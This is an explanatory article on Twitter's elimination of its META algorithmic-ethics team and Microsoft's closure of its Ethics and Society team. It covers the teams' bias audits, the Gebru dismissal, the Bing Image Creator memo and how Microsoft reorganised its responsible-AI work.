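# Microsoft's and Twitter's cuts to their AI ethics teams, and what AI ethics scholars made of them

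## Company AI ethics teams before the cuts

In November 2022, shortly after Elon Musk bought Twitter, the company eliminated its META team, which studied bias in Twitter's algorithms. In March 2023 Microsoft laid off the last members of its Ethics and Society team, which helped product designers apply the company's AI principles. Microsoft kept a separate Office of Responsible AI, which sets company-wide rules. Other technology companies were shrinking similar teams at the time, though representatives of Microsoft, Google and Meta (Facebook's parent company, not Twitter's team) told Fortune (2023) that ethics remained a cornerstone of their AI research.

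Both teams belonged to an in-house ethics function, the people and procedures inside a company meant to find and reduce the social harms of its AI products, such as a lending model that repeats past discrimination. Ethics staff work alongside product teams, the engineers, designers and managers who build a product and decide when to release it. According to Data & Society's *Too Big a Word*, ethics staff often sit between those teams and the company's lawyers. They try to keep products from hurting users and to protect the company from lawsuits and regulators, two aims that may not coincide.

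### Why companies built them

Large technology companies began to build AI ethics teams around 2016. IBM (2024) says it appointed its first global leader for AI ethics in 2015. Microsoft set up an ethics committee in 2017, and Google and IBM followed in 2018, according to Euronews' *Voice mimicry and mind control* (2021), a Reuters report that drew on interviews with ethics chiefs at the three companies. The companies acknowledged that until then they had launched chatbots and photo-tagging services with few safeguards and dealt with misuse or biased results in later updates.

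Public failures drove companies to create AI ethics jobs. CCS Insight's *Microsoft Seeks Responsible AI* reported that Natasha Crampton, who heads Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, has named two of the company's own failures as formative: the chatbot Tay in 2016, and facial recognition software that failed on certain skin tones in 2018. In *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) traced the new jobs to a longer run of crises, including the Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook users' data, racial bias in software that scores defendants before trial, and tools built for the battlefield. Nearly everyone they interviewed cited outside pressure as a main reason their job existed. One said that ethics never makes a company money but "can save you a lot of money". Speakers at Silicon Valley ethics events also routinely presented the work as self-regulation that would stave off new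 laws. Teams that exist for these reasons are vulnerable to cuts if the pressure eases or executives stop fearing it.

### What the work consisted of

An algorithmic audit is a systematic test of whether an automated system treats groups of people, or kinds of content, differently. In spring 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI research team, wanted to examine pedestrian-detection data from Waymo, the self-driving car company that shares a parent with Google, to see whether a pedestrian's skin tone affected how the technology worked and how it handled people with wheelchairs or canes. According to Bloomberg's *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog*, Waymo employees asked why the researchers were interested in skin colour and what they planned to do with the results, and meetings dragged on for months before the team could go ahead. Waymo said it wanted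 any conclusions to be "reliable, meaningful and accurate".

Impact assessments are more routine. A team answers set questions about a planned system and whom it might harm. IBM's version covers the type of data the technology relies on, where it will be used and by whom, and whether someone could repurpose it to cause harm. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI*, every AI initiative at the company should be assessed against its internal rulebook, the Responsible AI Standard.

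Design exercises come earlier, while a product is still easy to change. The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Responsible Use of Technology: The Microsoft Case Study* records that Microsoft has used "community juries" to consult people about a technology. In another exercise, borrowed from computer security, staff take the role of an abuser and work out how to misuse the product.

The last kind of work is review before release, which can cost a company a lot of money. In 2020 a financial firm asked Google's cloud business for an AI system to judge people's creditworthiness, a market the unit thought could grow to billions of dollars a year. A committee of about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers voted unanimously against the project because the system would have to learn from past lending data and so risked repeating past discrimination. The committee then barred all deals of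 that type until research on bias had advanced. Microsoft's reviewers spent more than two years debating software that could reproduce a person's voice from a short sample, then approved it on condition that the company verify the speaker's consent.

### Where the work sat

A company can place AI ethics work in a central office, in a specialist team or inside its product teams. That choice largely determines who pays for the work and how much power the people doing it have.

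Microsoft's central Office of Responsible AI sets company-wide rules, prepares staff and customers to follow them, reviews sensitive uses of AI and helps shape public policy, according to the company's training material for other organisations. It is a corporate expense, so no single product team can save money by closing it. The office reports through Crampton to Brad Smith, the company's president, as she wrote in Microsoft's *Reflecting on our responsible AI program* (2023). OODA Loop reported that Google's Responsible Innovation team, founded in 2018 to apply the company's AI principles, sat in a compliance office within the global affairs division and carried out more than 500 reviews in a single year.

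Central reviewers can delay a launch, but usually only people above them can refuse one. Microsoft's senior leadership team makes the final decision on the most sensitive cases. *Aether Committee Microsoft*, an account of the company's advisory committee on AI ethics, describes how members gave the executives case summaries, often with several options and the trade-offs of each. At Google, a council of more than a dozen top executives and engineers held back new services for reading emotion from faces. These bodies could stop a product, and their members included people responsible for the company's business.

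A specialist AI ethics team advises product teams and often does its own research. Google's Ethical AI team was one, and Twitter's META team and Microsoft's Ethics and Society team broadly fit the description too. The division that houses such a team pays for it. Google's team sat within Google Research, reported up through the research manager Samy Bengio, and added positions under Jeff Dean, the company's head of AI. The team had no veto, and members told Bloomberg that Google took some of their advice but rebuffed or resisted several recommendations. Margaret Mitchell, who co-led the team, struggled even to persuade colleagues to replace "facial recognition" with "facial analysis" in their writing. She had to bring in people two levels above her to make the same request.

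Embedding makes staff inside the product teams responsible for ethics. At Microsoft, the leaders of engineering and sales groups nominate employees as Responsible AI Champs, who advise their colleagues on top of a full-time job. Their own group therefore pays them, and they keep their usual manager. Microsoft describes their role as "informing decision-makers, instead of policing". They can send a hard case up to the central office but cannot normally block a release. IBM's "focal points" do similar work in its business units and forward difficult projects to a central board. Embedded staff can see a product early, but they depend on the people whose plans they may have to question.

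Large companies combine these arrangements. Microsoft calls its combination a hub-and-spoke model, with central bodies as the hub and Champs as the spokes. A company with several arrangements can close a specialist team and still truthfully say it has an in-house ethics function.

### The charge of ethics washing

Outsiders could see the new committees and job titles but seldom the decisions behind them. Ethics washing is the charge that a company uses ethics teams or principles to look responsible without changing what it does. The term comes from "greenwashing", which means making a polluting business look clean. *Real or artificial?* (Times Republican, 2019) reported that sceptics were already calling the industry's ethics campaigns "mere window dressing". Two years later, rights activists told Reuters that a committee inside a company cannot be truly independent and that competition limits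 how much it will disclose.

The credit-scoring refusal is evidence against the bluntest form of the charge. Google gave up possible revenue months before any journalist reported the decision, which suggests it wasn't seeking publicity. But the companies' own ethics chiefs supplied the examples, and outsiders could not compare them with the products that passed review. Companies rarely discuss products they chose not to launch, Metcalf and colleagues noted, so good decisions stay hidden as well as bad ones.

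### What ethics staff told researchers

Before the cuts, Metcalf, Moss and boyd interviewed 17 people for *Owning Ethics*, all at well-known companies with more than 1,000 employees and a large presence in California. They also did fieldwork at industry meetings. They called their subjects "ethics owners" because "owning" a project in corporate speech means being responsible for it. Two were outspoken workers without supervisory duties. Stanford HAI's *Inescapable Logics and Unresolvable Tensions* (2020) records that the others led teams or held senior posts, under titles such as "responsible AI lead" or "civil liberties lead".

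The researchers found that ethics owners had to challenge their industry's habits of thought while working within them, and named three of these habits. Meritocracy is the belief that success proves ability, which makes talented engineers seem qualified to judge moral questions too. Technological solutionism is the belief that ethical problems are technical faults that a checklist or a piece of code can fix. Under market fundamentalism, there is room only for ethics that does not hurt profits. A research leader said that staff would not follow an ethics procedure they saw as a roadblock without value, "because they don't have to".

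Ethics owners were unsure whether they belonged with the legal, research or product design teams, and which executive they should answer to. At nearly every meeting Metcalf and colleagues attended, someone raised the difficulty of getting ethics into annual staff reviews, which rewarded launches, clicks and revenue. The researchers feared that companies would end up making a show of ethics. One engineer admitted that in some cases "the appearance of effort matters more than results". The researchers did not accuse the staff of bad faith, and they thought it too early to know whether the work would make companies more ethical.

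*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) looked more closely at organisational obstacles. Rumman Chowdhury, one of its four authors, was then at the consultancy Accenture and later led Twitter's META team. In late 2019 the researchers held 26 interviews, most 60 to 90 minutes long, with people from 19 organisations. They excluded people in purely research roles and sorted the answers into common practices, emerging practices and hopes for the future.

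Much of the work was informal. Fourteen of the 26 interviewees worked alone, and 11 did the work as volunteers outside their official jobs. Their organisations mostly acted when the press or the law forced them to, and some interviewees used the fear of bad press in meetings by asking what would happen if ProPublica, the investigative news outlet, found out. Most said they lacked measures that captured the effect of their work. Staff inside product teams had to express that effect in clicks, new users or customer losses, and some thought a misleading measure was more harmful than none. A few described stress, and some had left their employers by the time the paper was submitted in October 2020.

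A few interviewees were more positive. They said their organisations had introduced reviews before problems arose, and spoke enthusiastically about having moved past ethics washing. When Rakova and colleagues took their early findings to a workshop at a machine learning conference, several groups there asked for the power to veto an AI system regardless of any other consideration, which few ethics staff had.

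The two studies can't show how common these conditions were, because both samples are small and Rakova and colleagues found participants partly through other participants' recommendations. Both studies also rely on accounts from people who wanted the work to succeed, and neither measured whether products improved. Still, the two research groups heard much the same complaints about rewards and authority from different samples. Moss and Metcalf added, in a talk that Stanford HAI reported, that an ethics owner's influence depends in part on support from top leadership. A change of owner or strategy can remove that support quickly.

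### The dismissals at Google

Google's Ethical AI team showed how such support could fail. Mitchell had pushed for its creation in 2017, and Gebru joined her as co-lead in 2018. Gebru was already well known for research showing that some facial recognition products worked poorly on darker skin. She told Bloomberg that she published partly to influence her own employer, because when internal advice failed, a paper could attract outside attention, which "changes things internally".

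In November 2020 a Google vice president, Megan Kacholia, told Gebru to retract a paper on the risks of large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, or to remove the names of its Google authors. The paper discussed BERT, a Google model used in the company's search engine. Gebru refused, set conditions, and wrote that if Google could not meet them she would agree on a last day at the company. On 2 December she learned that Google had accepted, with immediate effect, a resignation she says she never offered.

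Google's account differs. Dean wrote that the paper ignored too much relevant research, including work on reducing bias in language models, and that the authors had not submitted it for internal approval within the usual time. Several researchers replied that Google enforced that rule unevenly, and the co-authors said they had shown the paper to others at the company. In February 2021 Google also dismissed Mitchell, saying she had broken its code of conduct and security policies by moving confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Mitchell, who had publicly protested Gebru's removal, said she had tried to use her position to raise concerns about race and gender inequity. That month Google placed its responsible AI teams under one executive, Marian Croak. *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn* (Grant and Bass, 2021) described the change as an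 effort to stabilise the teams. Google told Bloomberg that hundreds of people there worked on responsible AI and that it was expanding the work.

Many scholars drew a harsher conclusion. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics January 2021* (2021) opened with a chapter by Katlyn Turner, Danielle Wood and Catherine D'Ignazio, who treated Gebru's case as part of a long history of discrediting Black women. The next edition, *The State of AI Ethics Report Volume 4* (2021), summarised an article in which Alex Hanna, a member of Gebru's team, and Meredith Whittaker called her exit a sign of a crisis in AI. It also covered a piece by Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, who asked who would hold large technology companies accountable if ethicists like Gebru could not.

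Earlier critics had mostly asked whether ethics staff had enough influence. After Google removed two prominent AI ethics researchers following specific disputes, scholars also asked whether a company would keep such staff once their findings concerned an important product. Many asked this again when Twitter and Microsoft made their cuts. Google had kept the researchers' team, however, whereas Twitter and Microsoft closed whole teams during much larger layoffs.

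## Twitter's META team and its elimination in November 2022

Twitter built up its META team in the months after Google removed Gebru and Mitchell. Gizmodo (2022) dated the team's formation to 2021, but Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes* (2021) described Kyra Yee as a META research engineer in September 2020, so a smaller group probably existed before Twitter publicly introduced the team in April 2021.

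Rumman Chowdhury left Accenture in November 2020 to found Parity AI, a start-up that helped companies audit their AI models. Two months later Twitter hired her and her team, and Parity continued under new leaders. In Tech Brew's *A 'building the plane as you fly it' moment*, an interview from her first months at Twitter, Chowdhury said she had judged the company by what her research at Accenture had found to matter. She looked for access to senior leaders and measures of success beyond user numbers and revenue. She also looked at how the company took bad news, and Twitter's response to complaints about its photo cropping had impressed her.

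META's job was to assess unintended harms in Twitter's algorithms and help the company decide which to tackle first. It tested the software that ranked, recommended and cropped posts, and was separate from the content moderation staff, who enforced Twitter's rules on what people could post. Chowdhury wrote questions for the staff responsible for each model, and their answers determined whether it was rated high, medium or low risk. META would then test the model with those staff. Her team was also preparing training for engineers and tools they could use to check their own models. She wanted META to act as "trusted consultants", so it relied on product teams' cooperation, as most specialist ethics teams did.

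Twitter also promised to publish what the team learned, including some of its unsuccessful attempts. Over the next six months, the company released two studies that reflected badly on its products.

### The image-cropping audit

In 2018 Twitter began using a model to crop photos so that pictures in the timeline would be more consistent in size. Its developers had trained the model on eye-tracking data to predict saliency, meaning how strongly each part of an image draws the eye. The model divided a photo into a grid and scored every point, and the software then trimmed the height or width to keep the highest-scoring point in view. If the scores were almost the same on the left and right, the software cropped around the centre.

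In September 2020 Colin Madland, a white PhD student, tweeted that Twitter's image-cropping software favoured his face over that of a Black colleague. Other users then ran tests, which thousands of people shared. Twitter replied in *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* that its own analyses had not shown racial or gender bias. Those analyses used 200 trials for each pair of groups, which gives a margin of error of about seven percentage points, enough to hide a modest bias.

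Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021), in *Image Cropping on Twitter*, ran a much larger test. Yee and Tantipongpipat worked on META, and Shubhanshu Mishra worked on another Twitter research team. They collected photos of celebrities from Wikidata, a public database that records many people's sex and ethnic group. They drew one photo at random from each of two groups, joined the photos side by side and recorded which person the highest-scoring point fell on. They did this 10,000 times for every pairing of Black women, Black men, white women and white men. An unbiased model would have picked each group half the time, give or take one percentage point.

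The model departed from an even split in every comparison that Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) listed:

| Comparison | Favoured group | Points above 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Women | 8 |
| White and Black people | White people | 4 |
| White and Black women | White women | 7 |
| White and Black men | White men | 2 |

The widest gap in the paper was between white women and Black men, where the model chose the white woman 63.5% of the time.

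In a follow-up test, the researchers scored each photo alone and compared the scores afterwards. The preference for women remained, but the racial gap among women shrank and the gap among men reversed. The model's scores therefore depended on the whole joined picture. Most of the photos had dark backgrounds, against which lighter skin may have stood out more. Yee and colleagues called this explanation speculative and said it would not excuse the result.

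They also criticised the rule of always using the single highest score. Two faces in a group photo might have nearly equal scores, yet the software would show the same one every time anyone posted the picture. The audit did not support some users' complaints that the software cropped to women's bodies. In samples of 100 photos of men and 100 of women, at most three crops per group missed the head, and those landed on things like the number on a sports shirt.

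The researchers recommended that Twitter drop this kind of cropping, because even a perfectly balanced model would decide for users how their pictures appeared. Twitter agreed that people should make that choice. It had begun testing uncropped photos in its phone apps in March 2021 and had given the feature to everyone by the time it published the audit in May. The website took longer, and in September a spokesperson still described the model's retirement as "a work in progress".

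Gizmodo credited META's research with the change. That is plausible, since the investigation took four months and colleagues could have seen its results well before publication. But the public complaints came first, and Twitter might have changed the product anyway.

### The study of political amplification

In October 2021 Twitter published *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021), a study of whether its ranking software gave some politicians a larger audience than others. The researchers used an experiment that the company had been running since 2016. When Twitter introduced personalised timelines that year, it left a random 1% of users on the old version, which showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. The researchers compared this group with a sample of 4% of the remaining users, whose timelines the software ranked.

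Their measure of amplification was:

amplification = (share of ranked-timeline users who saw a set of tweets ÷ share of chronological-timeline users who saw it) − 1

At 0%, a party's tweets reached the same proportion of both groups, and at 100% they reached twice the proportion of people with ranked timelines as of people in the other group. The researchers used tweets posted between 1 April and 15 August 2020 from 3,634 accounts belonging to national legislators in the United States, Japan, the United Kingdom, France, Spain, Canada and Germany. They counted only readers in the legislator's own country.

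Ranking increased the reach of all the major parties. In every country except Germany, the largest mainstream right-wing party gained significantly more than its left-wing counterpart. The gap was widest in Canada, where the Conservatives gained 167% and the Liberals 43%. In the United Kingdom, the Conservatives gained 176% and Labour 112%. Leaving out top government officials did not change the pattern.

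The researchers found no such bias when they looked at politicians individually, as party membership did not predict how much ranking helped each one. The party and individual results can both be true because politicians share readers. A party's total audience grows less when ranking shows two members' tweets to the same extra people than when it shows each member's tweets to different people. They also found no sign that ranking favoured the extremes, since far-left and far-right parties generally gained less than moderate ones. Among American news outlets, right-leaning sources had a small advantage, but its size depended on which of two media-bias ratings the researchers used.

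The experiment could not show why the right gained more, because it compared the whole ranking system with no ranking at all. Twitter's timeline combined many models that predicted whether a user would like, share or comment on a post, and any of them might have contributed. Politicians' own habits could also have produced the gap. Platformer's *How Twitter got research right* explained that right-wing politicians might write tweets that attract more comments, which the software would then rank higher. The two groups of users were also not fully separate, since people with chronological timelines saw posts that others had found through ranking and shared. The researchers thought this probably made their estimates too low.

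Even if Twitter had known the cause, it would still have had to decide what to do about it. Chowdhury told Platformer that nobody wanted Twitter to engage in "social engineering of people's voices", though she did want to prevent unfair political bias. Platformer's writer praised the company for publishing the results, but said the results were unlikely to prompt a congressional investigation and warned that "teams like this are fragile".

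### The bias bounty

Software companies often pay outsiders who report security flaws. In summer 2021 META applied this practice to social harms with a contest that Twitter called the first algorithmic bias bounty. Chowdhury had thought of the contest three years earlier at DEF CON, a hacking conference. Parag Agrawal, then Twitter's chief technology officer, approved the plan, and the team had about four weeks to clear it with the legal, security and marketing departments.

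From 30 July to 6 August anyone could examine the cropping model and submit evidence of harm, for prizes of $500 to $3,500. Entrants had to use both quantitative and qualitative methods, and they earned more points for explaining clearly how a bias would hurt a community. Around 30 entries arrived. Bogdan Kulynych, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, won first prize for showing that the model preferred faces that looked young, slim and light-skinned. Other winners found that it rarely chose people in wheelchairs and that it favoured English text over Arabic in memes. META's audit had tested only for race and sex, so the contest uncovered problems it had missed.

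The rules also awarded points for the number of people a problem affected. Sasha Costanza-Chock of the Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group, told Tech Brew that this discouraged entrants from studying harms to small groups such as transgender people. Twitter also took limited risk, because it had already published the model's code and was phasing the model out. Chowdhury hoped to turn the contest into a permanent programme, but acknowledged that this would need much more investment.

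### The takeover and the layoffs

In March 2022, about a month before he announced his bid for Twitter, Elon Musk argued that its algorithm "needs to be open source", meaning that anyone should be able to read the code. META seemed to share that aim. Yet Tangermann reports in *After Saying He Wanted an Open Algorithm* that Chowdhury told WIRED shortly before the layoffs that her team had been under firm instructions "not to rock the boat".

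The team hurried to publish its remaining research before Musk took control. Syme summarised WIRED's interviews with six former employees in *Twitter's team focused on ethics rushed to publish research papers*. One said they had known that "the runway would shut down when the Elon jumbo jet landed". The team used an open-access service that did not make them wait for peer review.

One of these papers came out about three weeks before the takeover. In *A Keyword Based Approach to Understanding the Overpenalization of Marginalized Groups*, Yee, Schoenauer Sebag and colleagues (2022) studied a model that left mildly abusive tweets up but kept them out of recommendations to people who did not follow the author. They compared the model's decisions with human reviewers' labels to find words that often appeared in tweets it had wrongly marked as abusive. These included the identity terms "gay",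 "muslim" and "lesbian"; slurs that the people they target have reclaimed; and words such as "racist" that people use when they object to abuse. The model could therefore reduce the audience of the groups it was supposed to protect. Retraining it with more examples of harmless tweets reduced the problem without much loss of accuracy.

Another paper, *County-level Algorithmic Audit of Racial Bias in Twitter's Home Timeline* (Belli, Yee and colleagues, 2022), appeared in November, after the layoffs. Rappler had reported in April 2021 that Twitter planned a fairness assessment of its home timeline, and this paper assessed the timeline for racial bias. Twitter did not record its users' race, so the researchers matched tens of millions of American users to their counties and used census data. For each user, they divided views by the number of followers and tweets, then calculated the share of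 each county's users who scored above the national median.

Counties with larger white populations had slightly fewer such users. The researchers reported no significant link with the size of the Black population, although their regression table shows a small positive link whose margin of error excludes zero. It explained less than 1% of the variation between counties. The method could not show how the software treated individual Black or white users, and the researchers did not adjust for whether a county was urban or rural.

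On the evening of Thursday 3 November, about a week after Musk completed the purchase, Twitter told its employees to expect layoffs. Chowdhury soon posted a screenshot that appeared to show her locked out of her work email. The next day Joan Deitchman, a senior manager on META, wrote that "the team is gone". Kristian Lum, one of its researchers, said Twitter had let go of the whole team "minus one". WIRED reported that the remaining member left later that month. Twitter also cut its human rights team in the same layoffs.

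Twitter laid off about half of its 7,500 employees. Musk said he had no choice because the company was losing more than $4 million a day, but Fortune (2022) noted that he gave no details of the losses. Financial pressure can explain cuts on that scale, but it doesn't explain why META lost nearly everyone. Chowdhury suspected that ideology played a part. In remarks to WIRED that the Berkman Klein Center (2023) republished, she said some people saw ethics teams as part of a "woke liberal agenda" and did not see their work as science. She was describing a general attitude, so her remarks do not establish why Musk closed the team.

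Several observers, including NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, contrasted the closure with Musk's apparent support for transparency. The two do conflict, but not completely, because an owner could sincerely want to publish the ranking code and see no need for a team to study its effects. The code shows how the software is meant to rank posts. To find out whom the ranking helped, Huszár and colleagues needed records of what millions of people had seen and a comparison group that only Twitter could set up.

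### Scrutiny of the feed after META

Musk repeated his promise in February 2023. Meyer (2023) thought a successful release could influence AI regulation, since large technology companies were resisting the transparency that the European Union wanted from high-risk systems. On 31 March Twitter published much of its recommendation code. It withheld the training data and the models' learned settings, so outsiders could study the design but not reproduce anyone's feed. Readers soon found labels that marked whether a tweet's author was a Democrat, a Republican or Musk. Twitter deleted the labels, saying it had used them only to collect statistics. In January 2026 the company, by then called X, published code for a newer feed that used technology from Musk's AI company, xAI.

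Outside researchers had to create their own comparison groups. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Germain Gauthier and three fellow economists reported a 2023 experiment in which they randomly assigned about 5,000 American users to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Users who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one moved towards conservative positions on some questions, including the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations into Donald Trump. Switching the other way had no comparable effect. One likely reason is that the ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after switching.

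Blaming these results on META's removal would be a mistake, because Huszár and colleagues had already found an advantage for the mainstream right in data from 2020, before Chowdhury joined and more than two years before the layoffs. The two studies also measured different things, the audience for politicians' tweets in one case and readers' opinions in the other.

European regulators can demand information that X does not volunteer. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, including risks from recommendation software. The European Commission opened formal proceedings against X in December 2023, and in January 2025 it asked for internal documents about the recommendation system. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million over misleading verification badges, a poor archive of advertisements and barriers to researchers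 who wanted public data. The fine did not cover how X ranks posts. In January 2026 the Commission widened its investigation of that question to include X's move to a recommendation system based on Grok, xAI's chatbot model.

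## Microsoft's Ethics and Society team and the office that remained

Twitter dismissed nearly all of its META team at once, but Microsoft cut its Ethics and Society team in two steps, about five months apart, and moved most of its members to other jobs in the company. Microsoft also kept its Office of Responsible AI, so it could argue that the team's work would continue elsewhere.

### Who did what

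The Office of Responsible AI wrote the rules, and the Aether committee advised on the science and engineering behind them. Green and Lim (2020), in *4 Lessons on Designing Responsible, Ethical Tech*, describe a third central group, Responsible AI Strategy in Engineering, which helped engineers adopt the necessary tools. They do not list Ethics and Society among these central groups. That team was part of Microsoft's AI organisation and worked on product design.

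Microsoft's rules are based on six principles: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. A former member of Ethics and Society said in Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* that people would read the principles and say, "I don't know how this applies." The team showed them how to apply the principles and wrote rules where none existed. At its largest, in 2020, it had about 30 members, including engineers, designers and philosophers.

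### The Judgment Call game

The team designed a role-playing game, Judgment Call, to help designers who were still working on a product imagine the harms it might cause. The team later posted the game publicly as part of a larger toolkit. *Judgment Call the Game* (Ballard, Chappell and Kennedy, 2019) describes the two existing methods the game is based on. Value sensitive design starts from the people a technology affects and what matters to them. Design fiction uses invented stories about a product to explore its consequences.

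According to Everyday Ethics' *Judgment Call The Game*, players first choose a real product or an invented scenario close to their own work. They list the people it affects directly, the people it affects indirectly and the people it leaves out. They then draw cards that assign a star rating, one of those people and an ethical principle. Each player writes an imaginary review of the product from that person's point of view, and the group discusses the reviews.

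Suppose a team is building software that turns written descriptions into pictures. One player might draw cards for a one-star rating, an illustrator and fairness. The illustrator isn't a customer and may never open the software, but the player has to explain why she would rate it so low. She might complain that strangers can type her name and get pictures in her style for free. The designers could then decide whether to block artists' names before anyone outside the company used the product. A player who drew five stars would have to work out what treating the illustrator well would involve.

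The game costs little, and its players need no training in ethics. But they only imagine what an illustrator would say, whereas Microsoft's community juries ask outsiders directly. The game also doesn't give anyone the power to act on a complaint, and the team soon had to make a very similar complaint about a real product.

### From about 30 people to none

In October 2022 a reorganisation cut Ethics and Society to about seven people. John Montgomery, a corporate vice president of AI, explained the decision to the team at a meeting, and Platformer obtained the audio. Montgomery said that Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, and Satya Nadella, the chief executive, were putting "very very high" pressure on staff to get OpenAI's latest models, and the ones after them, into customers' hands "at a very high speed". For that reason, he said, much of the team would move to other parts of the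 organisation.

One employee asked Montgomery to reconsider, and said the team had always been concerned with Microsoft's "significant" negative effects on society. "Can I reconsider? I don't think I will," he replied, because the pressures had not changed. When staff asked about the team's future, he told them it was not going away but "evolving". Product teams would take over some of the central group's responsibilities.

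Microsoft had a lot to gain from moving quickly. By Platformer's count, it had invested $11 billion in OpenAI, and it had told investors that each percentage point of the search market it took from Google would bring in $2 billion a year.

On 6 March 2023 the remaining members joined a video call described in the invitation as a "business critical update" from Montgomery. They learned that Microsoft was eliminating the team after all, as part of 10,000 layoffs across the company.

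The recording is strong evidence of how an executive justified the October reorganisation, but weaker evidence about the March closure, for which Montgomery may have had further reasons. Other parts of the story come from current and former employees whom Platformer did not name. They said that seven people were too few to carry out the team's plans, that leaders had lost interest in long-term thinking, and that the closure left a gap in the design of AI products. These employees knew the work first-hand, but had reason to stress its value. Microsoft later confirmed that the final cut affected seven people.

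### The Bing Image Creator memo

In 2022 the team wrote a memo about Bing Image Creator, which used OpenAI's DALL-E to make pictures from written descriptions. Testers had found that a prompt with just an artist's name and a medium, such as painting or photography, produced images "almost impossible to differentiate from the original works". The team warned of harm to artists and to people with a financial stake in their work, and told Microsoft to expect complaints and bad publicity serious enough to damage its brand.

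OpenAI had begun to give users full ownership of the images they made with DALL-E. The memo called this "ethically suspect" if the software had in effect copied someone else's picture. The staff also thought it likely that few artists had consented to their work being used as training data.

Much of this argument concerned Microsoft's reputation, the same appeal that some of Rakova and colleagues' interviewees had made in meetings.

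Platformer described two of the several safeguards the memo proposed. The first was to block prompts that named living artists. This would have removed the easiest way to imitate an artist, though users could still have described a style without naming anyone. The second was a marketplace that would show an artist's work for sale when someone searched for the artist's name, so that the artist might earn income from some of the demand.

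Employees told Platformer that Microsoft adopted neither safeguard before it launched the tool in a few countries in October 2022, the same month as the reorganisation. Microsoft replied that it had modified the tool before launch to address concerns in the memo, and that the memo had prompted more work by its responsible AI staff. Both accounts could be true if Microsoft made different changes from the ones the team wanted. Platformer's article does not identify Microsoft's changes, so readers cannot tell from it whether they helped artists.

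In February 2023 the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, which makes a rival image generator, and accused it of training on more than 12 million Getty images without permission. Microsoft took a different approach from the memo. In its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024), the company said it had promised to defend commercial customers against copyright claims over its AI tools' output, provided they had used the required safeguards. It had also given website owners more control over how its systems used their content. Those controls might help artists who have websites, but the copyright promise protects the customers who generate images.

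Microsoft has since built its own image models for Bing Image Creator. A long case study in Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) lists violence, nudity and child safety as the main risks the models' developers considered. They tested the first model without safeguards, added filters, and then made the filters stricter for pictures of children, even though this also blocked some harmless images. The case study does not discuss the imitation of living artists.

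### Microsoft's case for embedding

When the closure became public, Microsoft said that its overall investment in responsible AI was growing. Crampton defended the closure more fully in a post that Microsoft published in May 2023. She wrote that in 2022 the company had invested in the team behind the Azure OpenAI Service, through which customers use models such as GPT-4, and had moved former Ethics and Society members into user research and design teams that needed their expertise. She said the company had then made "the hard decision" to close what was left of Ethics and Society.

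Crampton mainly argued that a single team or discipline could not make a whole company responsible. Microsoft had already spread responsibility for privacy, security and accessibility across the business, and it was now doing the same with AI. Each core business group had senior leaders in charge of the work and a network of Responsible AI Champs to support it. Crampton said nearly 350 people worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full time and the rest as a core part of their jobs. She promised more hiring and more full-time posts.

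These figures count against the idea that Microsoft had given up on AI ethics. The seven people it laid off were equal to about 5% of the number working on AI ethics full time. The argument about scale is also reasonable, because Microsoft had more than 145,000 employees when Green and Lim wrote, and 30 specialists could not have sat in on every design meeting. Embedding can also change what a company rewards. Green and Lim report that each member of Microsoft's Cognition team, which worked on computer vision and augmented reality, agreed a responsible AI goal with their manager as part of twice-yearly performance reviews, and that Microsoft was extending the practice to other teams. Many of the ethics staff whom Metcalf and colleagues met had struggled to make this kind of change.

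The recording partly supports Crampton. In October 2022, Montgomery was already talking about moving the work into product teams, so Microsoft did not invent that explanation after the bad press. But he also gave speed as the reason for the change, which Crampton did not mention in the post. Executives may have believed both that embedded staff would be more effective and that they would delay fewer launches.

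Crampton did not say how many members of the team had moved, how much of their new jobs concerned ethics, or whether they could delay a product. Her comparison with security also supports her case less than it seems to. Every Microsoft product must go through a set security process, and central staff check that product teams have followed it, so embedded security staff have support from specialists outside their own group. In AI ethics, the Office of Responsible AI could still do the checking, but Microsoft had closed the team that helped designers work out what the rules meant. Engineers can also usually agree that a stolen password is a security failure, but they may well disagree about whether imitating an illustrator's style is a harm at all.

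### The structure since 2023

The number of staff grew at first. In the 2024 report, Microsoft said that more than 400 people worked on responsible AI, over half of them full time, so the full-time number had risen from 129 to more than 200. The company had over 140 Responsible AI Champs, more than 50 of whom had joined in 2023. It had also added full-time staff to build shared tools, attack its own systems to find weaknesses, and judge whether products were ready to launch. These are mostly testing and review jobs, which come later than the design work that Ethics and Society did.

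Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes a longer chain of command. A corporate vice president answers for each group's compliance, a division lead runs the process, and senior Champs keep product teams informed. The vice presidents sit on a Responsible AI Council, which meets quarterly and is led by Brad Smith and Kevin Scott. A board committee receives regular updates. Scott is also one of the two executives whose demand for speed Montgomery had cited. With him as a leader, the council has real authority but is not independent of the people who want products to ship.

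By September 2026 Microsoft had rewritten its Responsible AI Standard, with help from more than 80 employees on over 30 teams. The new version has core requirements for every AI system and extra ones for particular situations, such as software agents that act on a user's behalf. A new policy on emotionally sensitive conversations requires product teams to discourage users from becoming entangled with a chatbot, with stronger protection for young people. The company also updated its whistleblower policy to cover concerns about AI.

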